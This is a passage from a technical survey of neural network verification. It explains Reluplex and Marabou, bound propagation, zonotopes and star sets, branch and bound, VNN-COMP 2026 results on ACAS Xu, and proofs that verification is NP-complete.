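An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a SAT solver, which searches through true-or-false choices, with a second solver that checks whether the chosen conditions are consistent, for example in linear arithmetic. It can take each ReLU as "if z ≥ 0 then y = z, else y = 0", but the SAT solver may then have to try every activation pattern. Katz and colleagues found this approach practical only for very small networks.

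Their alternative extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex stores a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may temporarily violate the variables' bounds. Each equation expresses one variable, on the left, in terms of others on the right, and the algorithm can directly change only the right-hand variables. When a left-hand variable is out of bounds, simplex swaps it with a variable on the right of its equation whose own bounds allow the needed change, a step called a pivot, and then corrects the out-of-bounds value. If no such right-hand variable exists, the constraints contradict each other.

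Reluplex treats the total z and the output y of each ReLU as two separate variables that may disagree for a while. It works as follows:

1. It uses simplex moves to bring all variables within their bounds. If that is impossible, the current case has no solution.
2. It then checks whether y = max(0, z) for every pair. If so, the input values are a counterexample and the answer is SAT.
3. If a pair disagrees, it repairs the pair by setting y to max(0, z) or z to y. This may push other variables out of bounds, so it returns to step 1.
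4. If repairs to the same pair keep failing, it splits the problem into one case with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0.

As it runs, the solver derives tighter bounds from the equations. If the lower bound of z or y becomes positive, the unit must be on, and if the upper bound of z becomes negative, it must be off. In either case the unit becomes linear, so the solver doesn't need to split on it.

To see the repairs at work, take the false claim that the ramp function stays below 0.9. The equations are z₁ = x, z₂ = x − 1 and f = y₁ − y₂, and the query requires f ≥ 0.9. A run without bound tightening might go like this:

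| Move | x | z₁ | y₁ | z₂ | y₂ | f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| raise y₁ until f reaches 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| repair the first pair by raising z₁ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Both pairs now agree and every bound holds, so x = 0.9 is a counterexample. The algorithm found it without considering separate cases.

With f ≥ 1.2, the same moves lead to x = 1.2, z₂ = 0.2 and y₂ = 0, so the second pair disagrees. Raising y₂ to 0.2 lowers f to 1. Raising y₁ to restore f makes the first pair disagree again, and fixing that raises x to 1.4. Each further round adds 0.2 to x and gets no closer to a solution.

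Bound tightening ends this process. Since f = y₁ − y₂ ≥ 1.2 and y₂ ≥ 0, we have y₁ ≥ 1.2, so the first unit is on. Then x ≥ 1.2 and z₂ ≥ 0.2, so the second unit is on too. With both units on, f = x − (x − 1) = 1, which contradicts f ≥ 1.2, so the answer is UNSAT, again without a split.

Larger networks do need splits. Katz and colleagues split on a pair once it had gone through five repairs or related pivots, a threshold they chose by experiment. Splitting on about 10 percent of the units was often enough for bound tightening to settle the rest. Their program also traces a contradiction to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, the program can undo splits eight, seven and six at once.

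The limit on repairs and a suitable rule for choosing simplex moves together guarantee that the search ends. There are finitely many units to split on, and once all of them are fixed, only a linear problem remains. The search can still take very long, because the verification problem is NP-complete.

### The 2017 results on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues checked the ten properties on the prototype networks, with the following results. Each time is the total for all networks in that row, converted from seconds.

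| Property | Networks | Result | Hours | Splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| φ1 | 41 | proved | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| φ1 | 4 | timed out | – | – |
| φ2 | 1 | proved | 0.1 | 88,388 |
| φ2 | 35 | refuted | 22.9 | 284,515 |
| φ3 | 42 | proved | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| φ4 | 42 | proved | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| φ5 | 1 | proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| φ6 | 1 | proved | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| φ7 | 1 | timed out | – | – |
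| φ8 | 1 | refuted | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| φ9 | 1 | proved | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| φ10 | 1 | proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 property-network pairs, refuted 36 and timed out on 5. The finished runs took about 244 hours in total. The deepest chain of nested splits, on φ8, involved 69 of the 300 units.

The size of the input region explains some of the differences in running time. φ3, which covers a narrow box, took about 11 minutes per network, while φ1, which allows any value for both angles, took about 2.7 hours per network. φ7, which covers the entire input range, did not finish. But φ9 took 27.7 hours on a single network even though its box is small, so the size of the region alone does not predict the running time.

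Robustness queries on one of the networks show more directly how box size affects proof time. Proving robustness around one input took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 in each coordinate and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easier queries about whether a given output could reach a given value. All eight had a solution, and the time limit was four hours.

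| Solver | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 s |
| Gurobi (mixed-integer programming) | 3 | 1 s |
| Yices (SMT) | 2 | 1 and 37 s |
| MathSat (SMT) | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 s |
| CVC4 and Z3 (SMT) | 0 | – |

Gurobi was fast when it needed no case split and timed out whenever it needed one. This is weak evidence against mixed-integer programming, because the encoding used "a very large positive constant" M for every unit, and experiments by Tjeng and colleagues show how much a loose constant can slow the solver.

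With tighter bounds, the ranking reversed on a different task. Tjeng and colleagues looked for the smallest change that makes an image classifier choose a given wrong label, and their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from another group's paper, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but hardware differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

These running times are now mainly of historical interest. In VNN-COMP 2026, the time limit for the ACAS Xu benchmark averaged just under two minutes per instance.

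### From Reluplex to Marabou

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), published in the same year as Reluplex, combined ideas from both approaches. Its method used a SAT solver to choose which units were on or off, as in SMT solving, and gave the solver a linear approximation of the whole network's behaviour so that it could reject many choices early. For a single ReLU, the four big-M inequalities give the same approximation when *a* may be a fraction. Ehlers reported a large improvement in scalability but described the method as still "quite fragile and prone to timeouts" on difficult properties.

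Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. It began as a new implementation of the same algorithm, and its developers have since replaced much of it. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe these main changes:

- **Search.** A procedure called DeepSoI has replaced the Reluplex repairs as the default. It adds up how far all the ReLU pairs are from agreeing and tries to reduce the total to zero. A total of zero means that it has found a counterexample. If it has to split, it chooses the unit with the largest estimated effect on the total.
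- **Bounds.** After every split, Marabou recomputes bounds layer by layer through the network and uses them in the search. Reluplex derived its bounds from individual simplex equations.
- **Splits.** Marabou adds an extra variable for each ReLU before the search starts, so that a split only changes a bound. For a ReLU, this variable would be y − z, which is never negative, and the unit is on when it is 0. Simplex then no longer has to rebuild its equations after a split, which cut its running time by more than half.

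Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 of Marabou with an early version on 745 queries from four applications. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory use was 57 megabytes, compared with 604 for the old one. When Marabou runs on several processors at once, it by default divides the input box instead of splitting on units for networks with at most ten inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu.

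More recent work has improved how Marabou records and reuses contradictions. For example, in the ramp function, the first unit cannot be off while the second is on. A solver that records this as a rule, called a conflict clause, never has to explore that combination again. *PICID* (2025) extracts such rules from the proofs that Marabou can produce for UNSAT results. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses them in later queries about the same network. This is valid if the later query only adds restrictions, because a combination impossible in a large box is also impossible in any smaller box inside it.

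Marabou took second place at VNN-COMP in 2023. In 2024 it entered 11 benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). It did not enter in 2026 but remains in use, and Isac taught it at a workshop that July (*Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, 2026). NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, also uses the SMT approach and learns conflict clauses.

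### Choosing an exact method

A mixed-integer program needs valid, finite bounds on every unstable unit before the solver can start, and the quality of these bounds largely determines the running time. Reluplex can start with no bounds on the hidden totals and derive them during the search. Tools that use mixed-integer programming often depend on Gurobi, which requires a licence, while Marabou can run without Gurobi but may run faster with it.

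Both return a counterexample as values for the inputs and every unit, although a user needs only the input values to check it. The proof of an UNSAT result can be far longer. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units.

A mixed-integer solver can also look for the best counterexample by some measure, such as how far the output exceeds its limit. Tjeng and colleagues used this to find the smallest harmful change to an image. Reluplex stops at the first violation it finds, which may be neither the worst nor the nearest. Katz and colleagues therefore had to run several queries to estimate the largest safe change to one input, which they placed between 0.025 and 0.05.

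Neither approach is always faster. Wu and colleagues note that Gurobi and Marabou's own search can do well on different problems, so Marabou has a mode that computes bounds and then passes the big-M encoding to Gurobi. Trying both makes sense for a small network.

By 2026, few leading verifiers relied on an exact encoding alone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes the weakness of the big-M encoding to loose bounds and describes a shift towards hybrid methods. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, mainly combines fast bound calculations on graphics processors with splitting. Ladner and colleagues report that it still uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, after computing tight bounds on the hidden units. The runner-up, vibecheck, also includes a mixed-integer solver, and another entrant, Bright, can pass individual subproblems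 to one during its search.

The same four inequalities are used in problems other than checking a trained network. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) encodes the training process itself to prove how much damage an attacker could do by altering the training data. The weights are then also unknowns, so the formulas between layers contain products of variables and are no longer linear, but the encoding of each ReLU is unchanged. *FOMTools* (2026), a software package for optimisation algorithms, uses the encoding to compute an algorithm's exact worst-case performance. It solves additional LPs to tighten the bounds, then uses the results to tighten those on later steps of the algorithm.

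## Bounding the output and splitting the problem

To prove f ≤ 1.2 for the ramp function, a verifier needs only a guaranteed upper bound of 1.2 or less, which can take much less computation to find than the exact maximum of f. Most leading verifiers therefore bound the output first and split the problem into cases only where the bound is too high. In VNN-COMP 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools combined this kind of splitting with linear bounds computed on graphics processors (GPUs).

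### Upper bounds for the ramp function

The ramp function is f = y₁ − y₂, where y₁ = ReLU(x), y₂ = ReLU(x − 1) and x lies between −2 and 2.

Interval arithmetic combines the largest y₁, 2, with the smallest y₂, 0, and gives f ≤ 2, although no single x produces both values.

The triangle relaxation keeps track of x. If a unit's total z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, three inequalities describe its output:

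- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of y against z, the constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU itself follows two sides, and the third side is the straight line above it. For the first unit of f, this line is y₁ ≤ x/2 + 1. To maximise y₁ − y₂, an LP sets y₁ to x/2 + 1 and y₂ to its lowest allowed value, which is 0 for x ≤ 1 and x − 1 for x > 1. The difference rises until x = 1 and then falls, so its maximum is 1.5, the same bound that the big-M encoding gives with fractional variables.

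Solving LPs for thousands of units takes a long time. Linear bound propagation avoids them by using only one line above each ReLU and one line below it. The upper line is the third side of the triangle. The lower line can be y ≥ αz for any slope α from 0 to 1, since max(0, z) is never below αz. In f, y₁ counts positively and y₂ negatively, so an upper bound on f needs the upper line for y₁ and the lower line for y₂:

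f(x) ≤ (x/2 + 1) − α(x − 1).

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its maximum is at one end of the interval (or everywhere, if the line is flat).

| Slope α | Upper bound on f(x) | Largest value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | x/2 + 1 | 2, at x = 2 |
| 1 | 2 − x/2 | 3, at x = −2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5, for every x |

Depending on the slopes, the bound can be anywhere from looser than interval arithmetic's to as tight as the LP's. α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing all of them a little in the direction that improves the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop at any time and still be sound.

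In a deeper network, the method works backward from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line, one layer at a time, until only the inputs remain. It then sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the result largest. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which a GPU can do for many subproblems at once. The same calculation, applied to the preceding layers, gives the values of l and u for hidden units.

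None of these bounds is below 1.2, so none of them proves the property.

### Zonotopes and star sets

A verifier can also carry a set of possible values through the network. It starts with the input region and, for each layer, computes a set containing every possible output. If the final set lies inside the allowed region, the property holds. Zonotopes and star sets are common ways to represent these sets.

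A zonotope consists of a centre c and several fixed vectors g₁ to g_m, each multiplied by a coefficient that can take any value from −1 to 1:

c + ε₁g₁ + … + ε_m g_m.

Boxes and parallelograms are zonotopes. A linear formula turns one zonotope into another exactly, because it only has to be applied to the centre and the vectors. A ReLU that may be on or off bends the set, so the verifier encloses the graph of the ReLU in a parallelogram, which adds one new coefficient. For the ramp function, the steps are:

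- x = 2ε₁
- y₁ = 0.5 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂
- y₂ = 0.125 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.375ε₃
- f = y₁ − y₂ = 0.375 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ − 0.375ε₃

The largest value of f is 0.375 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 = 1.75. This is tighter than the interval bound because both units share ε₁, which preserves their common dependence on x. It is looser than 1.5 because opposite sides of a parallelogram are parallel, so the lower line of the second unit must have the same slope as its upper line, 0.25, even though a different slope would give a better bound.

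A star set also has a centre and vectors, but its coefficients satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so it can represent any polytope. When an exact method reaches a ReLU that may be on or off, it makes two copies of the star. One copy gets the condition z ≥ 0, and the other gets z ≤ 0 and an output of 0. For f, this produces three non-empty stars, one for each linear piece of the graph, and gives the exact range from 0 to 1. An approximate method keeps a single star and adds the three triangle inequalities. Solving an LP then gives an upper bound of 1.5 again.

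NNV uses both exact and approximate stars. In the competition it first ran the network on sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it found none, it tried approximate stars, then a tighter approximation, and finally exact stars where possible. The exact analysis can also return every counterexample in the input region, so a designer can see how far a failure extends.

### Branch and bound

Splitting on the first unit of f proves the property, as with the big-M encoding, but without an LP. When the first unit is off, the second is also off, so f = 0. When the first unit is on, y₁ = x, and the lower line with slope 1 gives f ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1.

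Branch and bound repeats this idea for as long as necessary. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem, and works as follows:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and bound the output.
2. If the bound rules out a violation, or no input satisfies the conditions of the subproblem, discard it. This is called pruning.
3. Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the subproblem. If one of them violates the property, stop and return it as a counterexample.
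4. If none does, split the subproblem in two and add both parts to the list.
5. Stop when the list is empty, which proves the property, or when time runs out, in which case the answer is "unknown".

The parts together cover the original region, so the original problem has a counterexample exactly when at least one subproblem has one (*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, 2026). Verifiers recompute bounds after each split to limit the number of subproblems, which can grow exponentially.

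Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Suppose a verifier proves f ≤ 1.2 by halving the interval for x wherever the bound is too high. With interval arithmetic it needs ten pieces, because between x = 1 and x = 2 the bound is 1 plus the width of the piece. With linear bounds and a well-chosen slope, it needs only two, −2 to 0 and 0 to 2.

A split also has to influence the bounds. Suppose the verifier splits on the second unit of f. In the off case, y₂ = 0 and f ≤ x/2 + 1, whose largest value over the original interval is 2, at x = 2. But the second unit is off only for x ≤ 1, so x = 2 does not belong to this case. α,β-CROWN uses the condition x ≤ 1 by adding a multiple of it to the bound:

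f(x) ≤ x/2 + 1 + β(1 − x), for any β ≥ 0.

The added term is never negative when x ≤ 1, so the bound remains valid within the case. At β = 0.5, the bound is 1.5. The same method gives 1.5 for the on case, so neither case is settled yet.

Recomputing the range of x settles both cases. In the off case, x lies between −2 and 1, so the upper line for the first unit becomes (x + 2)/3, which is at most 1. In the on case, x lies between 1 and 2, so the first unit is also on and f = 1.

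In a large network, the choice of which unit to split can determine whether the verifier finishes or times out. Trying every unit would be too slow, so verifiers estimate the benefit of each split. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the BaBSR rule scores each undecided ReLU by a quick estimate of how much the bound would improve. Another rule, FSB, shortlists high-scoring units and tests them more carefully. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) names FSB as the best rule available in α,β-CROWN. Marabou's best rule is pseudo-impact, the estimate its DeepSoI search uses to choose a split.

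The order in which a verifier takes subproblems matters mainly when the property is false. A proof has to deal with every subproblem, but a search that starts with the right one can find a counterexample immediately. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) therefore changes the order of the subproblems and keeps the existing rule for choosing which ReLU to split.

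### Splitting the units or the inputs

For f, splitting on the first unit is the same as cutting the input interval at x = 0. In larger networks, unit splits and input splits usually differ. A unit split fixes one ReLU as on or off, and the resulting region can have a complicated shape. An input split cuts one input's range in two, usually in the middle, so each part is still a box.

Cutting every input range in half creates 2⁵ = 32 boxes for five inputs and 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits, for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* gives this exponential growth as the reason that input splitting is impractical for images and that many recent tools split on ReLUs instead.

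With only five inputs, the advantages of input splitting outweigh this drawback. A smaller input box narrows the range of the totals in every layer, so one split may fix the state of many units at once. The verifier can also process a large batch of boxes on a GPU without adding separate conditions for each one. Making every side 16 times shorter would require about a million boxes, but the verifier can leave a large box whole wherever the bound is already good enough.

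PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs of smaller networks and the ReLUs of larger ones. Marabou makes a similar choice when it runs on several processors. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses which units Marabou splits, and tests it on ACAS Xu. It keeps pseudo-impact for the first three splits because pseudo-impact's initial strategy worked well on networks with few inputs.

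The simplest rule for choosing an input is to split the one with the widest range. For property φ3 ("clear-of-conflict must not have the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching"), each speed has a range of 0.2 after scaling, the direction θ has a range of about 0.019, and the other two ranges are smaller still. The verifier would therefore halve each speed range four times before splitting θ. Without pruning, this would produce 256 boxes that differ only in speed, even if speed hardly affected the scores.

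*Closing the Loop* describes a better rule that also accounts for how strongly each input affects the current linear bound. For example, if the bound changes by 0.1 per unit of speed and by 10 per unit of θ, multiplying by the widths gives 0.02 for speed and 0.19 for θ, so the verifier would split θ first. This rule adds almost no computation because the coefficients are already available from the bound calculation.

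A linear bound can also show that part of a box is safe, so that the verifier can remove this part without a split. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a method of this kind in α,β-CROWN called Clip-and-Verify. The ramp function illustrates the idea:

- The bound with slope 0, f ≤ x/2 + 1, is at most 1.2 for x ≤ 0.4, so a counterexample would need x > 0.4.
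- The bound with slope 1, f ≤ 2 − x/2, is at most 1.2 for x ≥ 1.6, so a counterexample would also need x < 1.6.
- Between 0.4 and 1.6 the first unit is always on. A new bound with slope 1 gives f ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1.

This proves the property without any split. The α,β-CROWN developers report that clipping more than halved both the problem size and the running time on one group of control problems. Clipping works with both input splits and unit splits.

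Input splitting has a weakness when a unit switches along a diagonal. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, demonstrate it with a network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1:

max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

The true maximum is 1, but linear bounds give 1.5. If a verifier repeatedly halves the range of x and keeps the upper half, the bound falls to 4/3, then 6/5, then 10/9, but never reaches 1, because every box at the corner (1, 1) contains part of the line y = x. The remaining gap matters only if the limit in the property equals the true maximum, since enough splits will prove the property for any higher limit.

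Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, cuts along such lines instead. With the cut y = x, the network computes y on one side and x on the other, so a single split proves the bound of 1. In general the tool has only linear bounds on a unit's total, so a third region may lie between the two cuts, where the unit remains undecided.

On the ACAS Xu networks, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, an older tool that splits one input at a time, in 93.5 percent of cases. In one φ3 case, DCut proved the property with 64 subproblems, while ReluVal needed about 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6 percent of cases, because it has to solve linear programs to find the limits of each slanted region. So for a network with five inputs, ordinary input splits with a sensitivity rule remain the better starting point, though slanted cuts may help on queries that would otherwise need a very large number of boxes.

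CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and units at the same time. It also repeatedly narrows the set of inputs that could still be unsafe.

### VNN-COMP and its ACAS Xu results

VNN-COMP compares verifiers on shared benchmarks. Each benchmark is a group of related instances, and each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost, and each team chooses a machine with a GPU or one with more CPUs. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools that finish within the time limit earn no bonus for speed.

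In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, which at least half the participants had voted to include. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400 points, followed by vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. The developers of vibecheck built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

Each of the 186 ACAS Xu instances has a limit of 116 seconds, which adds up to six hours. Ten of the 13 tools had the following results:

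| Tool | Main methods | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, splitting | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, splitting | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, splitting | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | zonotopes, splitting | 137 | 47 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT search with bounds | 139 | 44 | 3 |
| nnenum | star sets | 139 | 44 | 3 |
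| Bright | linear bounds, splitting | 133 | 46 | 7 |
| NNV | star sets | 130 | 47 | 9 |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds, no splitting | 54 | 38 | 94 |
| Agate | intervals, input splitting | 85 | 0 | 101 |

Three tools settled all 186 instances. For nnenum and Agate, the last column includes answers that the organisers judged wrong. Agate's zero in the "refuted" column comes from a late bug in its counterexample output. The official results also list 115 proofs by SobolBox, but this tool works by sampling, and its developer states that its "holds" answers are not sound.

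The last two rows indicate how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple computes optimised linear bounds once, without splitting. It proved 54 instances, all of them for φ3 or φ4. It could not prove φ1, which allows any value for both angles, for any of the 45 networks. Agate has much weaker bounds but splits the inputs, and it proved 85 instances. The three leading tools, CORA and Bright all combine better bounds with splitting. The leading three proved all 139 instances, CORA proved 137 and Bright proved 133. The comparison is only approximate, because differences in programming also affect these numbers and Agate is an early version.

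GPUs alone do not explain the success. nnenum used a machine without one and still completed all 139 proofs.

Ladner and colleagues list running times by instance number without naming the property. The answers fit the order φ1 to φ10, with 45 networks for each of the first four properties, so it is possible to match them with the results from 2017:

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | vibecheck, 2026 |
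| --- | --- | --- |
| φ1 | 41 proved in 2.7 hours each on average, 4 timed out | 45 proved in 3.3 to 5.4 s each |
| φ5 | proved in 5.4 hours | proved in 5.9 s |
| φ6 | proved in 50.1 hours | proved in 8.4 s |
| φ7 | timed out | refuted in 1.5 s |
| φ8 | refuted in 11.1 hours | refuted in 1.3 s |
| φ9 | proved in 27.7 hours | proved in 4.8 s |
| φ10 | proved in 5.5 hours | proved in 4.6 s |

All five property-network pairs that Reluplex left open are now resolved. Four hold, and the one for φ7 fails. Some of the speedup is due to newer hardware, and the teams could choose settings to suit a long-known benchmark, so a new user may see slower times on a different network of the same size. But the speedup of about 20,000 times on φ6 is too large for these factors to be the main explanation.

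The hardest instance appears to be φ2 on network N₃,₃ (previous advisory weak right, τ = 5 seconds). Vibecheck took 18 seconds to prove it, and α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each took about 13. Reluplex refuted φ2 on 35 of the 36 networks tested in 2017, but the competition tools refuted it on only 34 of them. Rounding errors in Reluplex or a small difference between the two versions of the property could explain the discrepancy.

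The 47 violations are less alarming than they sound. With the same matching, 39 of them concern φ2, which the networks' designers had considered acceptable to violate. Another six concern φ3 and φ4 on the three networks that Katz and colleagues had excluded from these properties. The remaining two concern φ7 and φ8. Property φ7 requires that neither strong turn have the lowest score when the aircraft are far apart vertically. The designers now have a counterexample to it, which Reluplex could not find.

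Queries about two networks at once are still harder. On the isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, PyRAT 40, vibecheck 38 and CORA 32, although the first three had solved the entire original benchmark. On the monotonic benchmark, four tools found counterexamples for all 50 instances, so it tests how well a tool finds counterexamples but not whether it can prove that an ACAS Xu network is monotonic.

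## Why verification is hard, and how to judge whether a query will finish

The general verification problem is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Still, in VNN-COMP 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, taking under two minutes on each.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all, and nobody has found one. In verification, the question is whether a network has a counterexample, and the counterexample is the certificate. Nobody knows a certificate for a "no" answer that is always short, so a "holds" result is harder to check than a "violated" one.

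### Writing logic as a ReLU network

The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It starts with a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables with "or", and any of the variables may have a "not" in front. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues showed that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT by turning any such list into a network.

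Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃)).

The inner sum counts how many of the three parts are true. If none is true, the ReLU outputs 1 and y = 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so it outputs 0 and y = 1. Without this cap on y, a clause with three true parts would output 3 and could make up for two false clauses elsewhere.

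The network then adds up the outputs of all m clauses. The total is m if every clause is true and at most m − 1 otherwise. The property "the total stays below m" is therefore false exactly when the list of clauses has a solution.

This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number. Linear inequalities cannot allow both 0 and 1 while excluding the values between them. If every input is ½, the three parts of every clause add up to 1.5, and every clause outputs 1. A verifier would then report a solution for every list, even a contradictory one.

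The network therefore needs an extra part that rejects intermediate values. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the one in the 2017 proof does not work. It computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and accepts x if the result lies between 0 and ε. For ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are 0, so it accepts a value that it should reject. They proposed this replacement:

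b(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x and ½, so b(x) is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring b(x) = 0 for every input completes the translation. According to Sälzer and Lange, Katz and colleagues also fixed this part in a later version of their paper.

The proof that verification belongs to NP had a gap too. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate but did not show that a short one always exists, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and an LP finds a counterexample if the pattern allows one. A standard theorem about LPs with rational coefficients guarantees a solution with a limited number of digits.

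Sälzer and Lange also showed that much simpler networks are enough for NP-hardness (being at least as hard as everything in NP). One hidden layer and one output suffice. For v variables and m clauses, their network computes

Σ (ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)) − Σ ReLU(1 − sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the inner sum of clause j and every input lies between 0 and 1. The first sum is at most v/2, and it reaches v/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second is 0 only if every clause is true. So the output equals v/2 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 600 ReLUs, twice as many as an ACAS Xu network. In deeper networks, limiting all weights and constants to three values, one negative, one positive and zero, does not remove the hardness either.

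### What changes when the number of inputs is fixed

The 3-SAT proof adds one input for every logical variable, so a puzzle with 100 variables becomes a network with 100 inputs. A network with five inputs can represent only a five-variable puzzle, which a person could solve by trying all 32 combinations. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that the proof does not show how difficulty grows when the number of inputs stays fixed and only the number of units increases. That question is more relevant to ACAS Xu.

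For one hidden layer, the answer comes from the limit on activation regions given earlier. N units make N flat cuts (a hyperplane arrangement) through the n-dimensional input space, and the number of regions is at most

C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n).

We can derive this limit by adding the cuts one at a time. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. A fourth line crosses the other three in at most three points, which divide it into four pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Four lines therefore make at most 7 + 4 = 11 regions, which equals C(4,0) + C(4,1) + C(4,2). The same argument works in n dimensions, because the earlier cuts divide each new cut into (n − 1)-dimensional regions that can be counted the same way.

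| Units in one hidden layer | Conceivable patterns | Regions with 2 inputs, at most | Regions with 5 inputs, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2,081 | 8,303,633 |
| 300 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 45,151 | about 19.9 billion |

For a fixed n, the limit grows roughly like Nⁿ/n!, which is polynomial in N. But a small number of regions helps only if the verifier can find them without trying all 2ᴺ patterns. A simple way is to start with the whole input polytope and add the cuts one by one. For each existing region, the verifier solves LPs to check whether the new cut crosses it, and splits the region if it does. The list of regions never contains an impossible pattern, so it never grows beyond the limit. Ferlez and Shoukry use a more efficient algorithm called reverse search, which moves from each region to its neighbours.

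They then solve one LP per region for each output inequality, as in the ramp function example. With m outputs and p output inequalities, the running time is at most proportional to

p · m · n² · Nⁿ⁺²/n! · T,

where T is the time for one LP. Listing the regions contributes n · Nⁿ⁺¹/n! to this product, and multiplying the two weight matrices to find a region's linear formula contributes m · n · N.

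So for any fixed number of inputs, the time is polynomial in the number of units. But the number of inputs appears in the exponent. With two inputs, doubling N multiplies the limit by 16, not counting the slower LPs, and with five inputs it multiplies it by 128. A single layer of 300 units with five inputs could require nearly 20 billion LPs for each output inequality, which at a thousand per second would take about 230 days. (Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar theorem for lattice networks.)

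### Deep networks and hardness with few inputs

The same method can handle deeper networks, but the number of regions multiplies from layer to layer. Within one region of the first layer, the inputs to the second layer are linear in x, so the second layer's units make flat cuts through that region. These cuts may differ from one region to the next. Each of the six layers in an ACAS Xu network has 50 units, which can divide a region into at most 2,369,936 parts. Over six layers, the limit is about 1.8 × 10³⁸ regions, which is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) conceivable patterns but far too many to list. Folding networks such as the zigzag described by Huchette and colleagues show that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

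For a network with L hidden layers of at most N units each, listing all regions takes time of roughly N to the power L·n. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this is essentially optimal in the worst case if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This widely believed but unproven hypothesis states that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables.

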